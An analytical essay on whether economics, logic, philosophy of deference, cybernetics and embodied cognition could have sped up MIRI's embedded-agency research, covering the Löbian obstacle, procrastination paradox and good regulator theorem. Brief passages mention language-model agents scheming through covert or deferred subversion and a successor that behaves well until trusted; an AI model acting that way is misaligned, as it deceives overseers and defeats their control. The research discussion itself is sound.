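Economists had a matching result for one part of the agenda early enough for researchers to use it. Holmstrom and Milgrom formalised the problem of perverse incentives, which underlies Goodhart's law and the cobra effect, in 1991. Manheim and Garrabrant wrote in 2018 that nobody had laid out these and related terms formally, which may be true of the terms, but they don't mention the 1991 model. A MIRI researcher who knew the model in 2014 could have started with an exact measure of the loss from using a bad proxy and a proof that the best response is sometimes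 to ignore the proxy. This supports the modest claim that some of the same answers would have come sooner.

The saving would probably have been small, because the four simple models in Manheim and Garrabrant's short paper can't have taken long to write. The economists' habit of asking about every task at once might have been worth more, because it leads directly to the question of what an AI system will neglect when its goal leaves something out. Hadfield-Menell later worked on this question with Simon Zhuang. According to *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), they formalised the idea that leaving some of our preferences out of an AI's goal can be catastrophic once the AI makes the best possible use of its resources. So someone who had studied the economics went on to produce a formal result about AI, though outside MIRI's agenda.

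Economics gave MIRI no reason to drop robust delegation as a confused problem. The rule of choosing uncrowded problems would not have excluded all of it either, since hardly any economists were working on principals who understand less than their agents. The economists' models also contain nothing on how an agent can trust a successor's reasoning.

More recent work has found a closer fit with existing AI systems. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) deals with groups of language-model agents that delegate tasks to one another and take instructions from people. Each side may know things the other doesn't, and their goals may differ, which are the two standard conditions for an agency problem. The paper's main case is scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues its own goals. It argues that alignment researchers have coined terms such as "covert subversion"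 and "deferred subversion" for behaviour that economists had already defined in mechanism design, the study of how to write rules for people with private information and their own interests.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) cites Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, but it is about the moral theory that bases right and wrong on what people would agree to, not the economics of contracts. The 2026 paper does apply the economics, and it suggests that alignment researchers are still renaming things economists know. Economists' usual remedies of pay, monitoring and restrictions may well suit a language model that hands part of its work to another of similar ability, but they help much less when the principal can't tell what its agent is able to do.

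## Testing the claim on trust in a smarter successor

An agent that hands over a task it can't check has to trust whoever takes it on. An embedded agent may have to trust its own future self in the same way, since that self could be far more capable after years of learning or a change to its code. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between a future self and a successor the agent builds, because both are parts of its environment.

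Soares and Fallenstein point out that a parent can't check a smarter successor by working out what it would do in every situation. A parent that could do this would already know all its successor's choices, so the successor wouldn't be any smarter. They call this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, who stressed in 1993 how hard it is for people to predict a smarter-than-human agent. Vingean reflection is reasoning about a successor without predicting its every choice. People do something similar when they plan the drive to a new city but not every step they will take there.

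According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), the usual theory of expected utility can't describe an agent that trusts a smarter successor without knowing what it will choose. The theory assumes logical omniscience, so an agent that knows its later self will choose rationally can work out what that self will choose. MIRI's researchers therefore studied agents that rely on formal proof. They didn't expect real AI systems to rely entirely on proof, but a single proof can cover all of a successor's actions. Engineers also use formal logic when they need very high confidence, as with autopilot software.

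### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose that an agent takes an action only if it can prove, from a set of axioms S, that the action will achieve its goal. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms but finds proofs much faster. It might reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if S proves that the action achieves the goal.
2. If everything S proves is true, any action the successor takes will achieve the goal.
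3. But by Löb's theorem, which also misled the agent in the five-and-ten problem, S can prove "if S proves this, it is true" only for statements that S proves anyway.
4. The agent would therefore have to prove in advance that each action the successor might take achieves the goal, which is the kind of checking that the Vingean principle rules out.

Programmers could add an axiom that whatever the system proves is true, including anything it proves with the new axiom. The system could then prove that it never proves 0 = 1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove this about itself, and an inconsistent system proves everything. The agent could therefore prove that any action achieves its goal. MIRI's researchers call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

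A weaker axiom, which covers only proofs that don't use it, avoids the contradiction. An agent with this axiom can trust a successor without it, but that successor can't trust another one like itself. An agent that starts with a hundred such axioms, each covering the proofs of the system below it, can have a hundred generations of successors, each with weaker mathematics than the one before.

The mathematician Nik Weaver gives a plainer example in MIRI's *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (2014). A designer won't build a spaceship without a proof that it won't blow up. A reliable program reports that it has found one. If the designer reasons strictly within one system, he can conclude from the report that a proof exists but not that the ship is safe. He must then check every line by hand, even though he already knows the check will succeed.

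The designer could adopt a rule that the existence of a proof is enough. But suppose the ship is safe if some conjecture is true, and a proof of its safety exists if the conjecture is false. The designer then knows that either the ship is safe or a proof exists, but doesn't know which, so the new rule still doesn't permit building.

The obstacle might seldom matter in practice, since programmers routinely prove useful things about programs even though no method works for every program. But it does affect at least one earlier design for a self-improving AI, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine, which rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite would be an improvement. To approve a version that searches for proofs slightly differently, it would have to show that the theorems this version proves are true.

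### Agents that never press the button

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a paper on "tiling agents", which build close copies of themselves, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They gave two ways to construct an endless line of agents in which each can justify starting the next and none falls below a fixed level of mathematical strength. These constructions avoid the steady weakening from one generation to the next, but they have drawbacks.

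*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benya Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if each theory in an infinite series proves the next one sound, then all of them have only "nonstandard models". A theory is sound if everything it proves is true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and consistent if it never contradicts itself. The theories in such a series may be consistent, but they are true only of number systems that contain extra, infinitely large numbers.

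In one example of what can go wrong, an agent wants someone to press a button on some day and doesn't care which. Each day it can press the button or leave the job to a copy of itself.

1. Today's agent knows that tomorrow's will act only on a proof that someone eventually presses the button.
2. It trusts tomorrow's proofs, concludes that the press will happen, and does nothing.
3. Tomorrow's agent reasons in the same way, as does every later one, and nobody ever presses the button.

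Every agent has proved something false, but none ever runs into a contradiction, because "someone will press the button on some day" is consistent with any finite number of days without a press. In a nonstandard model, the press happens on a day whose number is infinite.

Demski and Garrabrant describe the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox as two dangers that are hard to avoid together. The Löbian obstacle is that agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent. Agents that trust their future selves without a reason tend to be consistent, but they may put things off forever, which is the procrastination paradox.

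According to a discussion of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, two promising approaches fail the button test. One is a logic by Paul Christiano, and the other uses reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. Researchers can build agents that press the button, but these agents lack a desirable kind of trust in their successors.

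One participant found the paradox intuitively hard to take seriously. If there is a 1% chance that tomorrow's agent breaks down, waiting a day risks 1% of the button's value for no benefit, so an ordinary agent can avoid the paradox by pressing the button today. But that agent compares expected values, and the results Demski and Garrabrant describe apply only to limited procedures such as satisficing. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had only a crude extension to agents that use probabilities.

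### What logicians could have supplied

Alan Turing studied a similar sequence of theories in 1939. He started with a system of arithmetic, added the statement that it is consistent, then the statement that the enlarged system is consistent, and so on. After infinitely many steps, he combined the resulting systems and continued. He numbered the steps with ordinals, which continue past all the finite numbers with ω, then ω + 1, and so on.

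Turing proved that every truth of a certain simple form becomes provable at some stage. If every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, that is a truth of this form. In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman used a stronger principle at each step and extended the result to every truth of arithmetic. But there are many ways to describe a stage, and finding one that settles a given statement can be as hard as settling the statement directly.

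An agent that builds successors moves down through the ordinal stages that Turing and Feferman moved up. Ordinals can't decrease forever, so the chain of successors must end. An agent at stage ω can build a successor at stage one million, but at most a million more generations can follow. A researcher who knew Turing and Feferman's work could have seen quickly that infinite stages allow a longer chain but not an endless one, which would need something more unusual.

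Feferman's paper also contained the answer to a question in the tiling paper. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked for a system with the following property: if it proves "for every n, I can prove A(n)", it also proves "for every n, A(n)". Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, used Feferman's argument to show that no consistent system of the relevant kind has it:

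1. Number all possible texts, and let A(n) be "text n is not a proof in S of 0 = 1".
2. If text n isn't such a proof, a mechanical check shows this, so S proves A(n).
3. If text n is such a proof, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n).
4. S can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that it can prove A(n) for every n.
5. With the desired property, S would also prove that no text is a proof of 0 = 1. It would then have proved its own consistency, which a consistent system can't do.

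Weaver had been working on truth and circularity since about 2009. When he read the tiling paper, he immediately thought his ideas applied to it. In December 2013 he took part in a MIRI workshop on reflection in logic.

Weaver's remedy uses "assertible" statements, meaning those that someone could have a perfect rational justification for asserting. If A is true, it is assertible, but the system has no general law that assertible statements are true. Such a system can prove that all its theorems are assertible without contradicting Löb's theorem. Weaver then lets agents treat "A is assertible" as permission to do whatever A permits. In the spaceship example, "the ship is safe" and "a proof of its safety exists" both imply that its safety is assertible, so the designer may build it in either case.

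This lets the designer build the ship, but not conclude that it won't blow up. The designer's reasons for trusting the permission rule lie outside the system. Weaver (2025), in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, explains why the missing law, "if assertible, then so", can't simply be added. Anyone who used it in an argument and then counted the argument as rationally compelling would be reasoning in a circle, much like a system that affirms its own consistency. His 2025 system is consistent, but it also proves a statement that he reads as "we cannot rule out the possibility" that 0 = 1 is assertible. This should worry anyone who wants a machine to act on whatever is assertible.

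Delegation is harder, because the first agent has to accept in advance every judgement its successor might make. Weaver suggested letting the successor prove theorems but not act, or forbidding a machine from rewriting certain parts of its code. If the successor must act, the first agent can demand less of itself than of its successor. For example, an agent that accepts "it is assertible that it is assertible that the goal is achieved" can build a successor that has to prove "it is assertible that the goal is achieved". An endless line of successors would have to start with an infinitely large, nonstandard number of "assertibles" and remove one at each generation. Weaver doubted that any ordinary solution existed, and later said that the procrastination theorem made this idea precise.

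### Deferring to a better-informed self

Philosophers studied trust in one's later self through probabilities. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule called the reflection principle:

```
P_now(A | P_later(A) = x)  =  x
```

Someone who knows that tomorrow they will be 80% confident of rain on Sunday should be 80% confident of it today. In 1988 Haim Gaifman described a similar relation between a person and an "expert", whose probabilities the person adopts on learning them.

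The principle has well-known counterexamples. David Christensen imagined someone about to take a drug that makes people confident they can fly. William Talbott pointed out that people know what they had for dinner today and will have forgotten in a year, but shouldn't become unsure of it now. The principle is reasonable only if the later opinion comes from learning, without forgetting or malfunction.

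It also breaks down if the expert is unsure of its own opinions. Let A be the statement that the expert's opinions are exactly such and such. Given that they are, A is certain, so the principle requires the expert to be certain of A too. In "Deference Done Better" (2021), Kevin Dorst, Benjamin Levinstein and three colleagues therefore proposed a weaker condition, where E is an expected value:

```
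E_now(X | E_later(X) ≥ t)  ≥  t      for every quantity X and threshold t
```

The condition is that if the earlier self learns that the later self's expected value for some quantity is at least t, its own expected value should also be at least t. This provably holds exactly when the earlier self would be happy to let the later self's opinions guide any decision.

Suppose an agent must approve or reject a bridge design that is equally likely to be safe or flawed. Approving a safe design is worth 100, approving a flawed one is worth -150, and rejecting either is worth 0. The agent's later self will do calculations that the agent can't follow, and will give the right verdict 90% of the time whether the design is safe or flawed.

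| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Reject now | 0 |
| Approve now | 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25 |
| Let the later self decide | 0.5 × (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 150) = 37.5 |

The agent should leave the decision to its later self, even though it doesn't know what the later self will decide and can't inspect its reasons. I. J. Good proved a more general result in 1967, that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision, provided the later self updates correctly and wants the same things.

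Suppose the later self has a chance c of being perverse, rejecting designs it judges safe and approving those it judges flawed. Delegating to a perverse self is worth 0.5 × (0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 150) = −62.5. Delegation still has positive expected value as long as c is below 37.5%. If c is 10%, delegation is worth 27.5, and an approval should make the agent 82% confident that the bridge is safe. But if a perverse self could do 10,000 units of damage, c would have to be below about 0.4%. This is a good reason to want something close to proof when a successor is powerful.

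The calculation assumes that the later self is 90% accurate. An agent could estimate this accuracy from past verdicts, but that record may be a poor guide once the successor becomes much more capable or has a reason to behave well until someone trusts it. Good's theorem and the usual defences of the reflection principle also don't cover this case, because they concern a later self with more evidence, and this one has only thought for longer.

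Logical induction partly fills the gap. Garrabrant and colleagues proved in 2016 that a logical inductor comes to trust its own future probabilities. In the long run, if it assumes that it will later give a statement a probability above some level, then under that assumption it already gives the statement at least roughly that probability. This one-sided condition closely resembles the one Dorst and Levinstein's group published in 2021, and it covers opinions that change through thinking alone.

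### Strotz's inconsistent planner

The economist Robert Strotz asked in 1955 what people should do if their later selves will want something else. Schwarz, in *Rational procrastination*, has an example of a professor who needs to make an important phone call but values present pleasure more than future pleasure, and so keeps playing a computer game. Suppose the call takes 30 units of effort and brings a benefit of 40 later, and the professor halves the value of everything that isn't immediate:

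- Calling today is worth −30 + 40/2 = −10.
- Calling tomorrow is worth (−30 + 40)/2 = 5, as seen from today.

The professor decides to call tomorrow, but the next day the same calculation leads to another delay. The professor never makes the call and the agents never press the button, but for different reasons. The professor's preferences change as the call gets closer, while the agents all want the same thing and rely too much on one another. A 1999 model by the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin is a closer match. In that model, naive people put off a task because they wrongly expect their later selves to do it.

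One of Strotz's two remedies is to follow the best plan that one's later selves will carry out. This requires predicting what those selves will do, usually by reasoning backwards from the last decision. Soares and Fallenstein reject that method for smarter successors because it amounts to checking what the successor would do.

The other remedy is a commitment device, such as the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast. Ulysses knew about the Sirens in advance, but an agent may not know what it needs to forbid a smarter successor from doing. It also can't easily decide every response beforehand, because, as Demski and Garrabrant observe, there are far more ways of responding to observations than there are actions. With two actions and 20 possible observations, the less capable self would have to choose among over a million complete policies.

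Heath and Anderson (2009), in *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, argue that people keep procrastination in check partly through social support, so some of the control is outside the person. Restrictions from outside could similarly reduce how much a parent has to trust its successor, as with Weaver's assistant that proves theorems but can't act. They work only while the successor can't remove them.

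### Newer work on tiling

Research on tiling has since moved from proof towards expected utility. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* extends a 2025 theorem, apparently by Demski and two coauthors, about when an agent has no reason to modify itself. The theorem assumes, in effect, that the agent can count on its future self to make the best choice. The extension allows for error in this assumption. If the error is worth at most ε, the agent expects to gain no more than ε from any self-modification.

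For this to hold, the bound on the error has to apply to every observation that a self-modification could lead to. The error also has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, or it will be a permanent obstacle, and the extension doesn't show that it will shrink. Still, the extension needs only a bound on how wrong the agent is about the value of the successor's choices, not a detailed prediction of the successor. That brings it closer to the philosophers' question of when to let someone else decide.

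A reader of *seeking collaborators*, a post about the tiling agenda, asked how much the Löbian obstacle matters if designers accept a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that stays the same while the AI becomes more powerful. The reader thought the obstacle was important for systems that improve themselves all the way to superintelligence, but preferred research on systems with a fixed meta level because it might be easier to prove useful things about them.

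Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that programs able to rewrite themselves be required to supply a proof with each change. One can then prove properties of the whole system even though it keeps changing. If the proof checker never changes, the system doesn't have to prove that its own rules of reasoning are sound. The obstacle returns when someone wants to replace the checker with an equally strong one.

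### How much of the problem was new

Feferman's argument is a clear case of an older result that answered the researchers' own question. A logician who knew it could have saved Yudkowsky and Herreshoff from asking for something impossible. The mistake did little harm, since Weaver pointed it out before the end of the same year. The correction also didn't change the direction of the research. In early 2014, Weaver said that "something essential is missing" from the description of the obstacle and that people should look for ways to modify it, but the agenda published later that year still listed the obstacle as an open technical problem.

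Economists offered less on trusting a smarter successor than on flawed measures. In Strotz's model, the later self has different preferences but no greater ability, and the remedies depend on knowing roughly what that self will do.

Reading the literature on deference might have changed the agenda more. A MIRI researcher who started from van Fraassen's principle in 2012 could have asked how reliable a successor must be before it makes sense to give it a decision, instead of how to prove that its reasoning is sound. But this wouldn't have removed the paradoxes. Soares and Fallenstein report that early probabilistic logics face many of the same obstacles, and the philosophers' results didn't cover a successor that is better only because it thinks longer.

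MIRI wanted to design a machine that has to justify starting an equally strong successor, and it asked for an endless line of such successors. Turing and Feferman weren't trying to design such a machine, and van Fraassen and Strotz didn't ask for an endless line of them. But logicians have studied descending chains of theories for their own sake, so the procrastination theorem may be less new than MIRI's use of it.

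## Testing whether cybernetics or embodied cognition would have redirected the work

Logicians, economists and philosophers of probability had results that a MIRI researcher could have compared with problems on the list. Researchers in embodied cognition had few such results, but they disagreed with most AI researchers about what an agent needs to have in its head. Someone at MIRI who agreed with them might have started with different problems.

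### Agents without a central model

In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks began building robots that had no central model of their surroundings. Most robots at the time used their sensors to build a model of the room, planned a route with it and then moved. Brooks divided the work into layers, each of which ran more or less directly from sensors to motors. In one early robot, the bottom layer kept it from bumping into things. The next layer sent it off in a random direction every ten seconds or so, and a third picked out distant places and headed for them. A higher layer could override the one below, which otherwise kept running unchanged. The robot could get around a chair without any record of where the chair was, because it could use its sensors to find the chair again at any time.

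Brooks rejected complete, objective models of the world in which every object has its own entry. He accepted that a robot can have partial models, as he later told critics who thought he opposed all representation. A historical review that shares the title of his best-known paper, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes this reply.

Engineers who tried layered control found that higher layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change at the bottom could mean redesigning the whole controller. Brooks wanted layers to communicate by changing the world and detecting each other's changes, but very similar situations could call for different actions depending on the robot's goal. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, accepted that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that there is a limit to what a creature without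 concepts can do.

Researchers building on Brooks's work would have started by asking which tasks require a model at all. MIRI asked how an agent like Emmy can form good beliefs about a world too big to fit in her head, which assumes that she needs beliefs about most of it. Researchers following Brooks might also have reached subsystem alignment before 2018, since the parts of a robot made of layers that override one another can obviously interfere with each other. But Brooks's layers were simple reflexes, such as avoiding obstacles, so they would have learned little from them about Demski and Garrabrant's concern, which is a part that searches for solutions of its own.

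*Pengi*, by Philip Agre and David Chapman (1987), described a program that played a video game without an explicit model of it. In the game, a penguin runs around a maze of ice blocks, chased by bees, and can kill a bee by kicking a block into it. A conventional program would give each object a name and a position. The lecture notes *Situated Activity* contrast "block-213" and its coordinates with the names that a program like Pengi uses, such as "the block I'm pushing" or "the bee on the other side of this block next to me".

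These names are indexical, which means that what they refer to depends on who is using them and where, as with "here" and "I". They save a lot of work, because a rule about "the bee chasing me" applies to any bee, and the program never has to try it on each bee in turn. Complicated behaviour can also come from a few simple rules. Suppose the penguin has two rules, to run away when something chases it and to kick through any wall it hits. It will alternate between running and kicking for as long as the chase lasts, although neither rule includes an instruction to repeat.

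The planning researcher Matthew Ginsberg criticized machines that store the right response to every possible situation, and he extended the criticism to Pengi, which took a related approach. The usual worry is that the number of situations grows explosively with the number of objects. Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* with a small circuit that solved a problem involving 45 blocks with the help of a visual system. The circuit didn't need a response for every arrangement because it looked only at the blocks that mattered at that moment.

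Agre later asked what about the world lets such simple machinery succeed. In *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997), Agre and Horswill point out that nobody has to remember where a particular shop keeps its butter, because shops put butter in the dairy section and customers can see that section from a distance. Hospital staff can't see germs, so they treat a tongue depressor as clean if it is in its wrapper and dirty if it is in the bin. A cook doesn't need to remember whether the eggs are broken if he can see them in the bowl. In each case, people have arranged their surroundings so that a decision takes very little knowledge or thought.

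Agre and Horswill also describe a difficulty very close to MIRI's. If an organism and its environment are both physical mechanisms, the surface of the body is no more special than any other part of the whole. They wanted to avoid treating agents as "isolated black boxes" without dissolving agent and environment "into one big machine". Demski and Garrabrant drew the same contrast 21 years later with Alexei, who is the black box, and Emmy, who is part of the big machine. But the formal theory in *Lifeworld Analysis* starts from environments, actions and policies, so it assumes the division between agent and environment that Demski and Garrabrant want to explain.

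Researchers working in this style would have begun with the environment, asking which regularities a small agent can rely on and how it can create more of them. They would also have had to deal with goals that depend on a point of view. If a robot whose goal is to keep bees away from "me" makes an exact copy of itself, the two robots run the same code but have different goals. A robot that hands such a goal to a successor has to translate it first. MIRI's researchers asked instead how an agent's goals can survive a change in its theory of the world, and seem to have paid less attention to goals of this kind.

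The enactivists, who took their ideas from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, started by asking what makes something an agent. Their model of an agent is a living cell. The cell's chemistry produces its membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that produce it. Maturana and Varela called this self-production "autopoiesis". On this view an agent is a system that maintains its own boundary, and things matter to it because they help or threaten that activity, as sugar helps a bacterium.

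An enactivist agenda would therefore have started by asking where the agent stops and its environment begins. That looks promising, because Demski and Garrabrant consider drawing that line most of the work in decision theory. The enactivists can draw it for a bacterium but not for a trading program, which does nothing to maintain a boundary and is kept going by engineers and a data centre. Two copies of the program on different servers also raise problems that cells don't. The enactivist answer thus depends on how an agent is embodied, whereas MIRI cared only that it is embodied. MIRI also couldn't have borrowed a finished mathematical definition of autopoiesis. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, still treat describing it mathematically as a challenge beyond the scope of their paper.

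All three approaches would more plausibly have led MIRI to choose other problems than to reach the same answers sooner. But the evidence that reading about them would have had this effect is weak. When a reader brought up embodied cognition in 2018, MIRI explained why its subject was different and carried on. The researchers also wanted to understand agents that reason about proofs, predictors and successors, and a robot without a model of the world is least useful for studying that kind of reasoning.

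### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) presented a cybernetics theorem meant to show that controlling a system requires modelling it. Conant and Ashby thought this would reassure engineers that modelling was not a waste of time. They also thought it would give brain science a theoretical foundation, because a brain would have to model its environment to keep its owner alive.

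Their proof involves three quantities:

```
S        the state of the system, which varies at random
R        what the regulator does
Z        the outcome, which depends only on R and S

H(Z)  =  − sum over outcomes z of  p(z) × log₂ p(z)
```

H(Z) is the entropy of the outcome. It is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as the outcome becomes less predictable. For Conant and Ashby, the best regulators are those that make H(Z) as small as possible.

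A thermostat shows how the proof works. It is a variation on a worked example in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024). Cold, mild and hot days are equally likely, and the thermostat has three settings:

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool gently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | comfortable | too cold | too cold |
| Mild | too hot | comfortable | comfortable |
| Hot | too hot | too hot | comfortable |

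1. Suppose that on cold days the thermostat tosses a coin between heating and doing nothing, and that it does nothing on mild days and cools on hot ones. The room is comfortable 5/6 of the time and too cold 1/6 of the time, which gives an entropy of about 0.65.
2. Shifting probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers the entropy. If the thermostat heats on every cold day, the room is always comfortable and the entropy is zero.
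3. So the best regulator never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state.
4. It could still toss a coin on mild days between doing nothing and cooling, because both leave the room comfortable. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity and exclude it.
5. What remains is a rule that gives exactly one action for each state, R = h(S).

Conant and Ashby use "model" to mean only the rule h. If cooling were the best response to every state, a machine that always cooled would count as a model of the weather. A regulator can also keep entropy low and still fail. Daniel Scholten, who wrote a guide to the theorem, gave the example of a thermostat that reliably heats the room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit.

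Conant and Ashby knew about some of these limits. They wrote that a regulator might be equally successful without being a model, but that any such regulator would be needlessly complicated. They also admitted that "model" had so many definitions that one could seemingly make almost any claim true by adjusting them, though they believed theirs was worth singling out.

Wentworth was harsher in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), calling Conant and Ashby's paper perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He objected that its notion of a model is empty, and that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so the regulator doesn't need to model it.

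His repair adds a delay. The agent first receives some data X about the system, and has to decide what to store in its memory M. Later it receives more information, Y, which determines what task it faces, and it acts using only M and Y. Wentworth proves that M must be equivalent to the probabilities that the agent should assign to the states of the system after seeing X, provided that four conditions hold:

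- The agent makes the best possible decisions.
- Information arrives at different times, so that some of it has to be stored.
- Storage is costly, so the agent keeps no more than it needs.
- The later tasks are varied enough that whenever two sets of data call for different probabilities, at least one possible task calls for different actions.

```
same memory for data x and x′   if and only if   P(S | x) = P(S | x′)
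```

Suppose an agent looks for clues about whether a coin is under a red cup or a blue one. Someone will later offer it a ticket that pays $1 if the coin is under the red cup, at a price it can't predict. If some clues make red 60% likely and others make it 70% likely, the agent has to remember the difference, because at 65 cents it should refuse the ticket in the first case and buy it in the second. If two sets of clues both make red 70% likely, remembering which set it saw would waste space. But if the price is always 50 cents, the agent only needs to remember whether red is more likely than blue. So the variety of tasks it may face forces the agent to keep a full set of probabilities.

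This is a real result about when an agent needs a model, and it bears on the problem of embedded world-models because an agent much smaller than its world has limited storage. But the theorem assumes that the agent makes perfect use of the probabilities, which usually takes more computing power than such an agent has. It also assumes fixed inputs and outputs. Wentworth notes that he can treat each input separately because his setup contains no "decision-theoretic funny business", a condition that rules out predictors and copies. He wondered whether the original entropy-minimising problem might be more like embedded agency, since a regulator's choice in one state can change what is best in another. A researcher who later worked on the theorem concluded that the original problem was not more like embedded agency. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* drops the assumption that the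 outcome depends only on the regulator and the system.

### A version for embodied agents

Artificial-life researchers have built many simple creatures that do their jobs without any apparent model, which seems to contradict Conant and Ashby. Virgo and colleagues account for these cases by changing what it means to have a model. They describe the agent and its environment as two machines that affect each other at every step. Someone outside chooses a "good set" of combined states, such as those where a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a group of combined states that the pair never leaves once inside.

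From that group one can read off a set of beliefs:

```
beliefs in agent state x  =  all environment states y such that
                             the pair (x, y) is in the group
```

Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat switches the heating on at 20 degrees and off at 24. Before each step, the temperature is between 20 and 23 if the heating is on, and between 21 and 24 if it is off. An observer can therefore treat "on" as the belief that the room is between 20 and 23 degrees.

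These beliefs also change sensibly. Someone who knew the room was between 20 and 23 and the heating was on would expect 21 to 24 after one step. If the sensor then showed that the temperature had reached 24, they would be sure it was 24. When the thermostat switches off, its new belief is that the temperature is between 21 and 24, which is vaguer but still true. Virgo and colleagues allow for this by letting the imagined reasoner forget information. They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as updating its beliefs in this way and always believing that its goal is met.

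The theorem applies to every good regulator, including one whose goal concerns its own internal state, like an animal regulating its body temperature. It also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state and so, under the theorem, one belief that never changes. Most creatures fall somewhere between a doorstop and a detective, whose beliefs change as the evidence rules out suspects. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject the advice that engineers should always start by building a model. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) argues that the original theorem and a similar one from control theory define an internal model so loosely that they provide no evidence that agents need one. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that a doorstop's model is trivial, but they don't provide a way to measure how trivial a model is.

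For embedded agency, the most interesting part is that the observer has to specify where the agent's boundary lies, what its goal is and how it is achieving that goal. Virgo and colleagues don't think any of these is simply a property of the system. But Demski and Garrabrant wanted an account from the inside, for an agent that has nobody to draw its boundary. The theorem also covers only deterministic systems that move in discrete steps, and it isn't obvious how to extend it to systems that involve chance.

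A MIRI researcher who read Conant and Ashby in 2014 would have found a weak theorem. Anyone who trusted the title would have concluded that a capable agent needs a model of its world, which MIRI's researchers already assumed. Someone who checked the proof might have been annoyed enough to repair it, as Wentworth was, and the agenda would then have had a useful result several years earlier. Demski commented on Wentworth's post that he had had similar thoughts but hadn't taken the time to write them up. He had hoped to combine a repaired version with other theorems that derive an agent's beliefs and goals from its behaviour, and ideally to cover logical uncertainty, counterfactuals and tiling as well. So Demski, who co-wrote the agenda, knew the theorem by then and saw it more as a starting point for new work than as a tool ready to use.

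### Whether some questions should be dropped

The philosophy-trained commenter who criticised MIRI thought that more reading would show the search for a general theory of agency to be misguided. The argument draws on Wittgenstein and concerns normative concepts, such as health, function, mistake and goal, which involve a difference between right and wrong or between working and failing. To "naturalise" these concepts is to explain them using only ideas that involve no such difference, like causes and statistics.

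1. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. A heart that stops pumping has gone wrong, while one that beats silently has not.
2. A naturaliser might say that the function is whatever made ancestral hearts spread. But traits also spread by chance, so a history of what spread doesn't by itself separate functions from accidents.
3. To separate them, the naturaliser tends to use terms such as "information" or "fitness", which already contain the idea of something working properly. The commenter thought that every such theory either assumes what it should explain or fails to draw distinctions that everyone recognises.
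4. Goals and beliefs have the same feature, because an agent can fail to reach a goal and can believe something false.

The best-known illustration of the last step comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Every sum a student has done so far fits the rule of addition, but it also fits a strange rule that agrees with addition up to some number the student hasn't reached and gives 5 for every sum beyond it. The student's habits don't determine which rule is correct, because people also have habits of making mistakes.

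The commenter concluded that the concepts of intelligence and agency are rooted in the lives of creatures that have bodies, grow up, go hungry and die. Someone replied that people are made of parts and came from a cloud of hydrogen, so there must be some route from physics to minds. The commenter accepted that there was a causal story about how humans evolved, but denied that it explains what it is to have a goal. The distinction is fair, because evolution also explains how people came to do mathematics without explaining what makes a theorem true.

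The argument doesn't apply to most of MIRI's problems, however. The description of the five-and-ten problem includes the agent's goal, so we don't need to know what makes it the program's goal to ask how the program should pursue it. The same is true of logical uncertainty and the Löbian obstacle. Virgo and colleagues even prove a theorem about agents while leaving the agents' norms to the observer.

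The argument is more worrying for value learning, in which a successor has to work out what the original agent wants. If the agent's past behaviour fits many goals, as the student's sums fit many rules, more observation won't identify the right one without some further assumption. Philosophers who know the debate about rule-following could have warned MIRI about this. Their warning would have described the difficulty without giving MIRI a reason to drop the problem, because a designer still has to give the successor some goal.

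One contributor to an online discussion raised a separate doubt, suspecting that the philosophical question of the right theory of counterfactuals will never be answered. People can't say exactly how many grains of sand make a heap, and most accept that the word has no exact definition. Judgements about what would have happened might likewise rest on a jumble of experience that no compact definition captures, so every definition would fail in some cases. The contributor compared the problem to telling an AI to produce a cancer cure and do nothing else, which requires listing the consequences that count as part of producing a cure. Another participant thought the problem would disappear if researchers assumed, realistically, that agents have incomplete models of the world and imperfect knowledge of themselves.

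Demski and Garrabrant had considered both ideas. They allow that agents may invent counterfactuals and that none may be "correct". But they say this doesn't remove the mystery, because intelligent agents do something when they make decisions, and nobody knows how to write it down. They add that an agent without logical omniscience can still work out what it will do, so realistic limits don't remove the problem either. The case in which an agent knows its own action makes a general confusion easy to see, and that confusion concerns them more than the possibility that future machines will get stuck in this way.

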